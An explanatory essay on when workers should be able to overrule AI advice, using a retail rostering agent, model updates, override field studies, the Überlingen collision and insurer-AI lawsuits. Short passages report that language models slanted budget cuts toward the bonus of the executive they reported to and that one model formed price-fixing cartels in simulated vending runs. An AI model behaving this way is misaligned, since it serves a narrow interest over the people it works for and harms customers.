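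When the company was about to miss the target rather than clear it, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. This difference could be chance (p = 0.065), but the evidence for a gap between the chief executive and the other two supervisors combined is stronger (p = 0.027). In a follow-up where all the models reported to the chief executive, they cut an extra 12.2% when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2% when it belonged to another executive. Three of the eight models showed no such effect in the main experiment, and all eight are now fairly old.

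If newer models behave this way, a line telling the roster agent that it reports to the labour-cost team could lead the agent to roster fewer staff without being asked. Head office would have written the line, but the model's reaction to it would come from the supplier's training.

### When the supplier updates the model

A manager who has used the agent for two years has a fair idea of how well its aims match hers. An update from the supplier can suddenly make that idea wrong, even though the screen looks the same. Because the update may change which rosters appear and which one the agent recommends, the supplier is using part of the design right, whether or not anyone at the chain agreed to it.

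*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) shows how large the change can be. Two versions of Claude Opus reviewed the same 24 research papers. With one set of instructions, Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 95% of them and Opus 5.5 only 21%. When the researchers told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Across all the changes to the instructions, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 points, while the gap between versions was never below 43. The set of papers is small, but the study tests an explicit instruction from the deployer, which Park didn't, and the choice of version mattered more than the instruction.

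An AI's conduct can also change from one model to another. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, though with so few runs some of the difference may be due to chance.

The deployer may not know that anything has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the supplier keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, from product drift, where the supplier replaces or removes the model behind a name. In both cases, the deployer's software keeps calling the same name, and nothing in an old test result shows that it is out of date. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance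 between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### What the employer can do

The chain should test a model before buying it, as Park recommends, but with its own dilemmas and policies written into the prompt. It needs to check that the agent's choices can shift in both directions. The agent should agree to a smaller crew when a street closure will keep customers away, and should refuse to leave one person alone in the stockroom however tight the budget is.

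The same tests can then detect an update. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases in which the old and new versions give different outcomes. If the chain reruns 200 past Saturdays and the recommended roster changes on 30 of them, the drift is 15%. The chain should also run the old version twice, because a model can give different outcomes for the same input. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for this in 2023. A changed roster may well be better, so a person should review those 30 Saturdays.

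Fixing the model version helps only for a while. Suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), and even a dated version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June. It concludes that OpenAI changed the model without announcing it, but this is an inference from a single case.

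A contract should therefore define what counts as a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers alter models, safety policies and the systems that serve the models without changing the address that customers use. The chain should ask for notice of all of these changes. It should also ask to keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one, because a month's notice is of little use if the old version disappears on the first day of that month. A retailer probably can't get a supplier to retrain a model for it, but notice is a much smaller request, and the chain can ask for it regardless of what the law requires of suppliers.

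If a change arrives anyway, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent until it passes its tests again. Store managers would have to write their own rosters in the meantime, so the chain can follow this rule only if they still know how.

Switching supplier can change which options are available, but only in some areas. On dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku in one. On physical safety and honesty, switching between them would not have helped the chain. The chain could instead download an open model and run it on its own machines, where it would control when the version changes. It would still have to test each new release, since *The Moving Target* (2026) found that trust test scores shifted by about 6 to 9 points between successive releases of four open model lines.

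Some rules don't need to depend on the language model. Ordinary scheduling software can reject any roster that leaves someone alone in the stockroom, whichever model drafted it.

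## Do people decide better when they may overrule the AI?

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 of them right. A worker reviews them all and overrides 100. Forty of her overrides correct errors, and the other 60 overturn correct recommendations. She catches 40% of the AI's errors, but the firm ends up with 880 correct decisions instead of the 900 it would have had by accepting every recommendation.

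If a share *p* of a person's overrides are right, each override adds an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 right decisions. When the stakes are equal across decisions, letting people overrule the AI helps only if more than half of their overrides are right.

As the AI improves, it gets harder for a person's overrides to do more good than harm. The worker overrode 40% of the wrong recommendations and 6.7% of the right ones, so she was six times as likely to override an error. She needed to be more than nine times as likely, because the AI gave nine right recommendations for every wrong one. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, anything above four times would have been enough. With one that is right 99% of the time, she would need to be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who improves decisions with one model can therefore make them worse with a more accurate one, even if she overrides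 right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before.

Unequal stakes change the threshold. If correcting an error gains *G* and overturning a right answer loses *L*, overrides do more good than harm when *p*, the share that are correct, is above *L/(G + L)*. A store manager who rejects a roster that leaves someone alone in the stockroom may prevent an injury, while a needless rejection may cost a few hours' wages. If the gain is three times the loss, she can be wrong in almost three overrides out of four and still do more good than harm. The worker's 40 good and 60 bad overrides would then produce a net gain of 40 × 3 − 60 = 60 units. The firm also has to count the manager's time, since reviewing 1,000 recommendations at a minute each takes nearly 17 hours whether she changes any or not.

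In practice, a firm rarely knows *p*. It sees what happened after each override, but not what would have happened without it.

### Hiring against the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating but could still choose whom they liked. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. The longer stays were worth a lot to the firms, because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

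The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant ahead of a higher-rated one, and divided the total by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. If ten greens and ten yellows apply for five jobs and a manager hires three greens and two yellows, each of the two yellows was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 28%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

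Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

This is a correlation, because the firms didn't pick managers at random to follow the test. The data also don't show job offers, so a yellow hired after every green had turned the job down looks like an exception. To check the result, Hoffman and colleagues took applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job there later, and compared them with the people hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate is too noisy to mean much. The managers might have been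 accepting shorter service in exchange for faster work, but where the firms measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people.

These managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A store manager who picks a Saturday schedule, by contrast, has to work with the result. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and Hoffman and colleagues point out that human judgement may be more valuable in complex work. They cite research by Li and Agha, who found that expert reviewers notice things about the quality of scientific proposals that a CV doesn't show.

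### Experiments that blocked overrides

A more direct way to value overrides is to block some of them at random. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), software at a car-parts retailer flagged products for removal from particular stores, and merchants could decide to keep them. For each product in the experiment, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

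That average combines opposite effects at different stages of the product life cycle. Merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. The average gain on a growing product was about three times the average loss on the others, but there were far fewer growing products. A plausible explanation is that software has little sales history to learn from for a newer part, while a merchant may know which cars will need it.

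Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, ran two experiments. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes its pricing system. An algorithm sets a price for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear can discount it further. A manager's discount is the same in every country, even if demand differs. These overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

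The company ranked the overrides by comparing the profit margin it forecast at the manager's price with the margin it forecast at the algorithm's price. To limit the risk, the first experiment covered only the lower-ranked half. For 15 days, Zalando blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products, without telling the managers who had proposed them. The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and blocked overrides of every rank. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers had tried to discount.

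| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Change in sales | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, lower-ranked half only | −65% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | −27% | +11% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | −50% | −32% |

The 237% figure looks so large partly because the base was small. With the overrides in place, half of that sample made a profit, which was partly cancelled out by the other half's loss. In the second experiment, the gain from blocking low-ranked overrides was much smaller and could be due to chance. The evidence that the better overrides made money is stronger.

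Zalando's results suggest that a company could do better by allowing only the higher-ranked overrides than by allowing all overrides or none. A company that looked only at the average in the second experiment might miss this and conclude that it makes no difference whether managers can override the algorithm.

Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which is one reason for caution. Another is that two weeks is a short time in fashion, where a discount that clears summer coats out of the warehouse may pay off later. Short trials are even less suitable when people have only just received the right to decide. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices, they didn't start using it for two months, so a two-week trial there would have found no effect.

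### Bail judges and missing outcomes

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override it. By law, judges there may consider only these risks, so unlike a store manager, they have a single agreed goal.

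Judges who release fewer defendants tend to see less misconduct, whatever their skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe the answer directly, because the algorithm's 80% includes people whom the judge detained, and a detained defendant can't miss a court date. Using only the low-scoring defendants whom judges released makes the algorithm look better than it is if judges have any skill, because the people they released were then safer than the people they detained with the same scores. The raw data are compatible with almost any conclusion, since the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero, if every detained defendant would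 have misbehaved, to 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

To narrow this down, Angelova and colleagues relied on the city assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 12% for the whole group, including defendants whom stricter judges detained. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, but the researchers got similar results with other methods of extending it.

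The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The roster agent's records would have the same gap. If the agent proposes a crew of six, the manager calls in nine and the day goes smoothly, nobody learns whether six would have been enough, but if she accepts six and the queue reaches the door, everybody sees the shortage. Judging her by how each Saturday went would therefore make needless overrides look harmless and accepting the agent's roster look riskier than it is. The records would also omit overrides she wanted to make but avoided for fear of blame. To fill the gap, the chain could copy Zalando and use the agent's roster on a few randomly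 chosen disputed Saturdays, as long as that roster was safe.

### Private information or noise

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience and politics. The clearest difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An employer therefore can't assume that the people who override least know best when to override, even though the hiring managers who made fewer exceptions got better results.

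Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They built a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the information on file, without anything else the judges noticed in court. The good judges did better than the algorithm that predicted their decisions, so what they noticed was useful. The others did worse, which suggests that the extra information mostly made them inconsistent.

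For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive, but it matches a finding about salespeople that Huelden and colleagues cite. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built software that imitated salespeople's past pricing, and its recommendations raised profits in a field experiment. Software that imitates a person can be useful simply because it is more consistent than the person.

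Private information should matter most where the software has little data. At a large retailer, managers improved on forecasts by overriding them when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, according to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*. This fits the pattern at the car-parts retailer. The roster agent would have little data to go on for a new store, or for the first Saturday after a rival closes.

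Some of the profit from Zalando's better overrides may have come from managers' freedom to exceed the limits on its algorithm. The company limits how far the algorithm can change a price in a week, in case the forecast is wrong. Huelden and colleagues believe that when overrides were profitable, the forecast often favoured a bigger discount too, and the manager's agreement made it safe to go further. They didn't test this. If they are right, the managers were valuable partly as a second opinion, and Zalando might get some of the same profit by loosening the limits.

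### Incentives, habits and workload

People with good information may still have reasons to misuse it. The retail forecasting study also found that overrides did harm when managers faced pressure from stakeholders or had incentives that didn't match the company's. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* suggests limiting the influence of such stakeholders or changing what they stand to gain. One option is consignment, where the retailer pays a supplier only for goods that sell. In the roster example, a manager whose bonus depends on short queues but not on wage costs has a reason to add staff every week and justify it as local knowledge.

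But fixing the incentives may not be enough. At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, the managers who set clearance prices earned bonuses in proportion to revenue, and the pricing software was designed to maximise revenue. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. When Zara introduced it more widely, managers often ignored its recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that in the 2010 winter sale, managers followed them 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

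The managers still followed an old rule of thumb and cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The price that brings in the most revenue sometimes leaves a few coats unsold, but unsold coats are easier to notice than lost revenue. The median weekly price cut was zero in the software's recommendations and 20% in the managers' decisions. The longer the stock was likely to last, the more often managers departed from the recommended price.

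Workload affected managers differently. With each extra price to set in a product group, managers in countries with Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the software's recommendation, perhaps because the old rule was quicker. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to do so, although the evidence for this is weaker. A busy store manager could similarly let the agent decide or go back to last month's roster.

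Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011, it started showing managers their revenue relative to the value of their initial stock, which had no clear effect. In 2012, it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could judge whether the current one was good. Franchise managers' adherence rose by more than nine percentage points relative to that of managers in the other countries.

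All the countries got the new screens at the same time, and managers in the comparison group had helped to design them, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. It also measures how often managers agreed with the software, not how well they chose. Revenue improved over the period, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca don't estimate what each override was worth. Some managers who overrode the software may well have been right.

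### Dividing the work between people and AI

Most of these systems are older predictive tools that turn records into a price, a forecast or a risk score, and Zara's dates from before 2010. With an agent built on a language model, a store manager could type that the school fair is on Saturday and get new rosters, so she could give the system some of what she knows without overriding it. But a language model can also generate arguments for its recommendation. These might dissuade her from a good override as easily as from a bad one, given how effective such models were at selling sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The 5.77% loss and the 90% of judges therefore can't be taken as estimates for AI agents.

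Newer field research covers less structured work. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment by Krakowski and colleagues (2025) with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company. The experiment tests the idea that the way people work with AI should suit each person's preferred way of thinking. If that is right, giving every manager the same override screen may be a mistake.

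Having a person review every AI recommendation doesn't reliably improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which radiologists who saw an AI's predictions were no more accurate on average, unless they also had contextual information about the patient. Another way to combine human and AI judgement is to give some cases to the AI and others to the person.

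Suppose that 800 of 1,000 Saturdays are ordinary and 200 are unusual. The agent gets 776 of the ordinary ones and 124 of the unusual ones right, the same total of 900 as before. The manager, working alone, gets 640 of the ordinary ones and 150 of the unusual ones right, a total of 790. But if the agent handles the ordinary Saturdays and she handles the unusual ones, they get 776 + 150 = 926 right, and she has only 200 rosters to think about.

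This works only if somebody can tell beforehand which Saturdays are unusual. Zalando's ranking similarly used a forecast to separate the overrides worth keeping from the rest. But a forecast can't account for information it doesn't have, so an override based on a manager's knowledge of an unannounced street closure would be rated as a mistake. The chain could reduce this problem by letting managers choose a limited number of Saturdays on which they make the decision themselves.

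The chain could also let only its best managers override the agent, an idea the bail results might support. But those managers would be hard to identify, because a store manager decides far fewer cases than a bail judge. A manager who makes ten overrides a year, each no better than a coin toss, will still get at least seven right in 17% of years. In a chain with 300 such managers, about 50 would look skilled each year through luck alone. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker decision-makers to focus on what the better ones use, which doesn't require the employer to rank everyone correctly.

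Dividing the work by type of Saturday needs less data from each manager, because the chain can pool data from all its stores. Three hundred stores produce 15,600 Saturdays a year, which might be enough to show whether managers do better than the agent on Saturdays with a street closure and worse on the rest.

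## When should AI advice be binding?

If the chain lets managers overrule the agent on some Saturdays but not others, it needs a rule for each kind of Saturday. The strictest rule is binding advice, which a worker has to act on. Less strict rules could require her to look at the advice, give a reason for not following it, or get someone's permission first.

### Five rules and what they cost

Suppose managers want to depart from the agent's recommendation on one in ten of the chain's 15,600 Saturday rosters a year. Suppose also that studying a roster properly takes five minutes, writing down a reason takes another five, and getting an area manager's approval takes half an hour of two people's time.

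| Rule | Time it adds per year | Local knowledge | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker may ignore the advice | none | kept, if she uses it | all her bad overrides go through |
| Worker must consider it | 1,300 hours | kept | fewer careless decisions, if she really looks |
| Comply or explain: she may depart if she records a reason | 130 hours | lost when it is hard to write down | fewer weak overrides, and fewer good ones |
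| Override only with a second person's approval | 780 hours | lost when the approver doubts it or can't be reached | fewer bad overrides, if the approver can spot them |
| Worker must follow it | none | lost | every AI error goes through |

The duty to consider costs ten times as much as the duty to explain because it applies to every roster. It is also hard to enforce, since software can record that a roster was on the screen for five minutes but not whether anyone considered it.

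A comply-or-explain rule lets head office learn from managers' reasons for overriding the agent. If 40 managers write "street closed", the agent probably needs data on street closures. But the rule discourages overrides based on knowledge that is awkward to record. For example, a manager may not want to write that her new cashier freezes in front of a queue if the cashier might one day read the file.

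A second person's approval raises the share of overrides that are right only if that person can tell right ones from wrong ones better than chance. Of the 100 overrides in the earlier example, 40 were right and 60 wrong. An area manager who approves half of them at random lets through 20 right ones and 30 wrong ones, which halves the damage only because there are half as many overrides. If she instead approves 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, overriding does more good than harm.

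Apart from the duty to consider, the rules differ mainly in how hard they make it to override the advice. Suppose a right override gains the firm one unit, a wrong one loses it one unit, and the manager is right with probability *p*. Overriding puts a burden of *c* units on her, and she feels a share *s* of the firm's gain or loss. She will override when *s(2p − 1) > c*, that is, when *p* is above *½(1 + c/s)*.

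If saying no is no burden, she overrides whenever she is more than 50% sure. If she has to fill in a form that is a burden of 0.2 to her, and she cares about the result as much as the firm does, she needs to be 60% sure, which usefully removes her weakest overrides. But if she feels only a quarter of the gain or loss, the same form raises the threshold to 90%, and a burden of 0.25 stops her altogether. This assumes she knows how likely she is to be right. If she doesn't, the form removes good and bad overrides alike.

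### Why two crews must obey the same machine

The clearest case for binding machine instructions comes from conventional automation in aviation. An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders (radios that report identity and altitude) and applies rules that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. If another aircraft gets too close, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend.

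Pilots have little time to debate an advisory, which usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets world aviation standards. The system can also strengthen or reverse an advisory, and the FAA, the US regulator, tells pilots in its *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) to start responding to the change within 2.5 seconds.

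When both aircraft have the equipment, the two systems coordinate, so that if one crew gets an instruction to climb, the other gets one to descend. Suppose the aircraft are at the same height and each can move 300 feet up or down in the time left:

- If both crews obey, they pass 600 feet apart.
- If one obeys and the other stays level, they pass 300 feet apart.
- If one obeys and the other does the opposite, they are still at the same height.

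A crew therefore can't judge its own manoeuvre separately from the other crew's. It may work for either aircraft to climb, as long as both crews follow the same assignment, so the software doesn't have to be better than the pilots at choosing which one should.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the crew received an automated advisory to climb, while the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The timeline by BFU (2004), the German accident investigators, records two remarks in the Tupolev's cockpit: "It says 'climb'" and, about the controller, "He is guiding us down". The Tupolev kept descending, and the Boeing's crew followed their advisory and descended too. The aircraft collided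 at 34,890 feet, after each had descended about 1,100 feet, and BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) lists 71 deaths.

The Tupolev crew's decision to descend was understandable, because pilots routinely follow controllers' instructions and descending might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. But a controller may not know about an advisory, and so may contradict it.

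The rules at the time were also unclear. ICAO's training guidance had advised since 1997 that a pilot who received conflicting instructions "should follow the RA" (the resolution advisory), as ICAO (2002) reminded governments after the collision. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found ICAO's regulations ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. Yet the investigators' report, quoted in the same article, states that the equipment's design allowed for only one procedure after an advisory, which was to follow it.

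A similar collision nearly happened over Japan in January 2001, when a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. People were injured in the near-collision, and the report on it came out eleven days after Überlingen. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the changes that followed. In August 2002, ICAO asked governments to take urgent action to stress that pilots must follow advisories. In March 2003, its council adopted a standard requiring operations manuals to cover collision avoidance. The standard applied from that November, and ICAO rewrote the pilots' procedures the same year.

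The amended procedures in ICAO (2003) replaced "should" with "shall", so pilots must follow a collision-avoidance advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the rule, also lets crews turn off resolution advisories when an abnormal procedure or limited aircraft performance calls for it.

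The rule applies even when the pilot can see the other aircraft. ICAO warns that the aircraft she sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that appearances can mislead, particularly at night. So the rule overrides the pilot's own information where it is least reliable, but lets her act on dangers the collision-avoidance software wasn't built to judge.

The duty is also brief, because the crew goes back to following the controller once the conflict is over. During the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. ICAO acknowledges that some pilots still ignore advisories or do the opposite, so even a clear rule with an obvious purpose doesn't guarantee that people will follow it.

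### Sepsis alerts and nursing-home stays

Hospitals have used similar rules with much weaker justification. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, *Wall Street Journal*, 2023) describes a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center whose patient triggered an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which, like sepsis, can raise the white blood cell count. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and she said she faced discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood, and the alert turned out to be wrong.

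This is one nurse's account, and she was also a union representative. The rule has some basis, because missing a case of sepsis is far worse than doing an unnecessary blood test. If it is 50 times worse, ignoring the alert makes sense only if the nurse is more than 98% sure that the patient doesn't have sepsis. But she had relevant information that the alert didn't use, and nobody else's safety depended on her doing what the software predicted she would do. A quick call to a doctor could be a reasonable check, but the threat of discipline makes it safer for a nurse not to ask.

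The best-known dispute concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that manages care after a hospital stay. Its nH Predict tool predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with a database of six million others. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying. More than a year later, a federal judge called that decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars. The judge ruled on her coverage and did not decide whether naviHealth's staff had been free to disagree with the tool.

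According to Healthcare Finance News, STAT later reported that staff had a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families repeat this and allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated. UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

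No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims continue, because the insurer's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether the company used the tool to decide coverage. But it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommended care, including medical directors, so it treated incentives as relevant to who really decided.

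As of UnitedHealth's September filing, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. These dates may slip because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September gave the plaintiffs' experts an extra month and asked both sides to propose other extensions.

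The complaint's most quoted claim, that the tool has a 90% error rate, is also unproven. The figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The complaint claims that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing research on a different kind of insurance. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. The other 99,800 would go unreviewed, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

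### Advice that is binding in practice

A target like the one STAT reported would leave staff almost no discretion, whatever the company called the tool. For Walter's predicted 16.6 days, a margin of one per cent is about four hours. If the target applied to a whole caseload, an employee with 50 such patients would have 8.3 spare days to share among them. She could give one patient an extra week, but would then have little more than a day for the other 49. A cap on overrides also makes the advice binding once she has used up her allowance, even if she knows more about the next case than any other.

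Time limits can have the same effect. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna allege that software let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If this is true, the doctors' right to disagree would have meant little, since nobody can read a medical file in a second. Cigna is contesting the case. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million people.

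Monitoring puts subtler pressure on managers to agree with the agent. Suppose head office emails them a weekly table showing how often each of them did so. Head office may only want to know where the agent does badly, but a manager who sees herself at the bottom will probably conclude she should agree more often. Head office could collect the same figures without circulating them.

Usually, only people who reject AI advice have to justify their decision. A manager who rejects the agent's roster has to write a reason, but can accept a bad one with a click. The chain could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a reason on a random 5% of accepted rosters. That would be about 700 reasons a year, which would take 59 hours at five minutes each.

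The chain could test how binding the agent's advice is in practice by mixing some deliberately bad rosters in with the recommendations, with a check to stop them from reaching staff. If managers approve 80 out of 100 rosters that leave someone alone in the stockroom, the advice is mostly binding in practice, even though they have the right to reject it. The test wouldn't show whether managers approved the rosters because of pressure, haste or trust in the agent, so somebody would still have to ask them.

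### The conditions for each rule

Let *r* be the share of cases in which a worker would override the AI. As before, a share *p* of her overrides are right and gain *G* each, while the rest lose *L* each. Each override also costs other people *k* if they had planned on her following the advice, and giving her the choice costs *t* per case in time and delay. Discretion is better than binding advice when:

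*r[pG − (1 − p)L − k] > t*

Suppose a manager overrides one in ten of the AI's rosters and is right 40% of the time, gaining $300 when she is right and losing $100 when she is wrong. If nobody else is affected, each override gains 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average, or $6 per roster. Checking each roster takes her five minutes, which costs $2.50 at $30 an hour. The net gain is $3.50 per roster, or $35 per override, so the chain should let her choose. But if each override also costs another store more than $35, the AI's roster should be binding.

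Four conditions favour binding advice:

- Little time. Delay makes *t* larger, and a rushed person is likely to be right less often.
- A need for coordination, which makes *k* larger. At Überlingen, it was enormous.
- Tested reliability, since *p* falls as the AI improves unless the worker becomes choosier.
- No useful private information. Someone who overrides at random is right only as often as the AI is wrong, so with an AI that is right 90% of the time, *p* is 10%.

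Discretion makes more sense when there is time to think, when other people don't depend on the worker following the advice, when nobody has tested the AI in similar cases, or when the worker has information the AI lacks. The comply-or-explain and approval rules suit cases in between, but approval needs somebody who is both informed and available.

The reliability of binding advice has to come from testing, because a mistake spreads to everyone who must follow it. If a staffing agent misreads a public holiday and 300 store managers have to follow its schedule, all 300 stores are short of staff at once. When the managers decide for themselves, an occasional misjudged Saturday affects only a few stores at a time.

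### Two decisions in the roster example

The first decision is which roster to use on the Saturday of the school fair. The manager has known about the fair for weeks, but the agent may not know about it. She has until Thursday noon to decide, and her choice has little effect on other stores. If the figures above are roughly right, overriding is worthwhile even when she is wrong more often than right. She should therefore be free to depart from the agent's three rosters, and a short reason is enough. The chain could offer a few common reasons to tick, such as "local event", and leave the text box optional.

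For the second, suppose the chain has a pool of relief cashiers, and two stores each have a cashier call in sick on Saturday morning. Only one relief cashier is free. The agent compares both stores and sends her to the second, but the manager of the first thinks her own store needs the cashier more and wants to phone her on the way to redirect her. There is a 60% chance that the manager is right about how busy her store will be, in which case it gains $100. Otherwise, it loses $20 in wages. Her store gains $52 on average, so redirecting the cashier looks sensible to the manager. But the second store loses $90 without the cashier, which leaves the chain $38 worse off on average.

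There is little time here, the stores depend on each other, and each manager sees only her own side. These are good reasons to make the assignment binding, with an exception for safety like the one pilots have. If the assignment would leave somebody alone in the stockroom, the manager could refuse it and call the area manager.

The chain would first have to test the agent on past Saturdays and then run it as ordinary advice for a few months. Pilots obey software whose rules stay the same from one flight to the next, but the agent's rules may change when the supplier updates it. After each update, the assignments should go back to being advice until the agent has passed its tests again.

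## How does the prospect of blame change whether people follow AI advice?

A manager who is free to reject the agent's roster may still accept one she thinks is wrong, because she expects more blame for her own mistakes than for the agent's. Suppose the chain takes one point off her annual review if she accepts a wrong roster from the agent, and two points if she uses a wrong one of her own. If exactly one of the two rosters is right, and hers is right with probability *p*, she loses an average of 2(1 − *p*) points by overriding and *p* points by accepting. She loses less by overriding only if *p* is above two-thirds. If she cared only about being right, she would override whenever *p* was above one-half.

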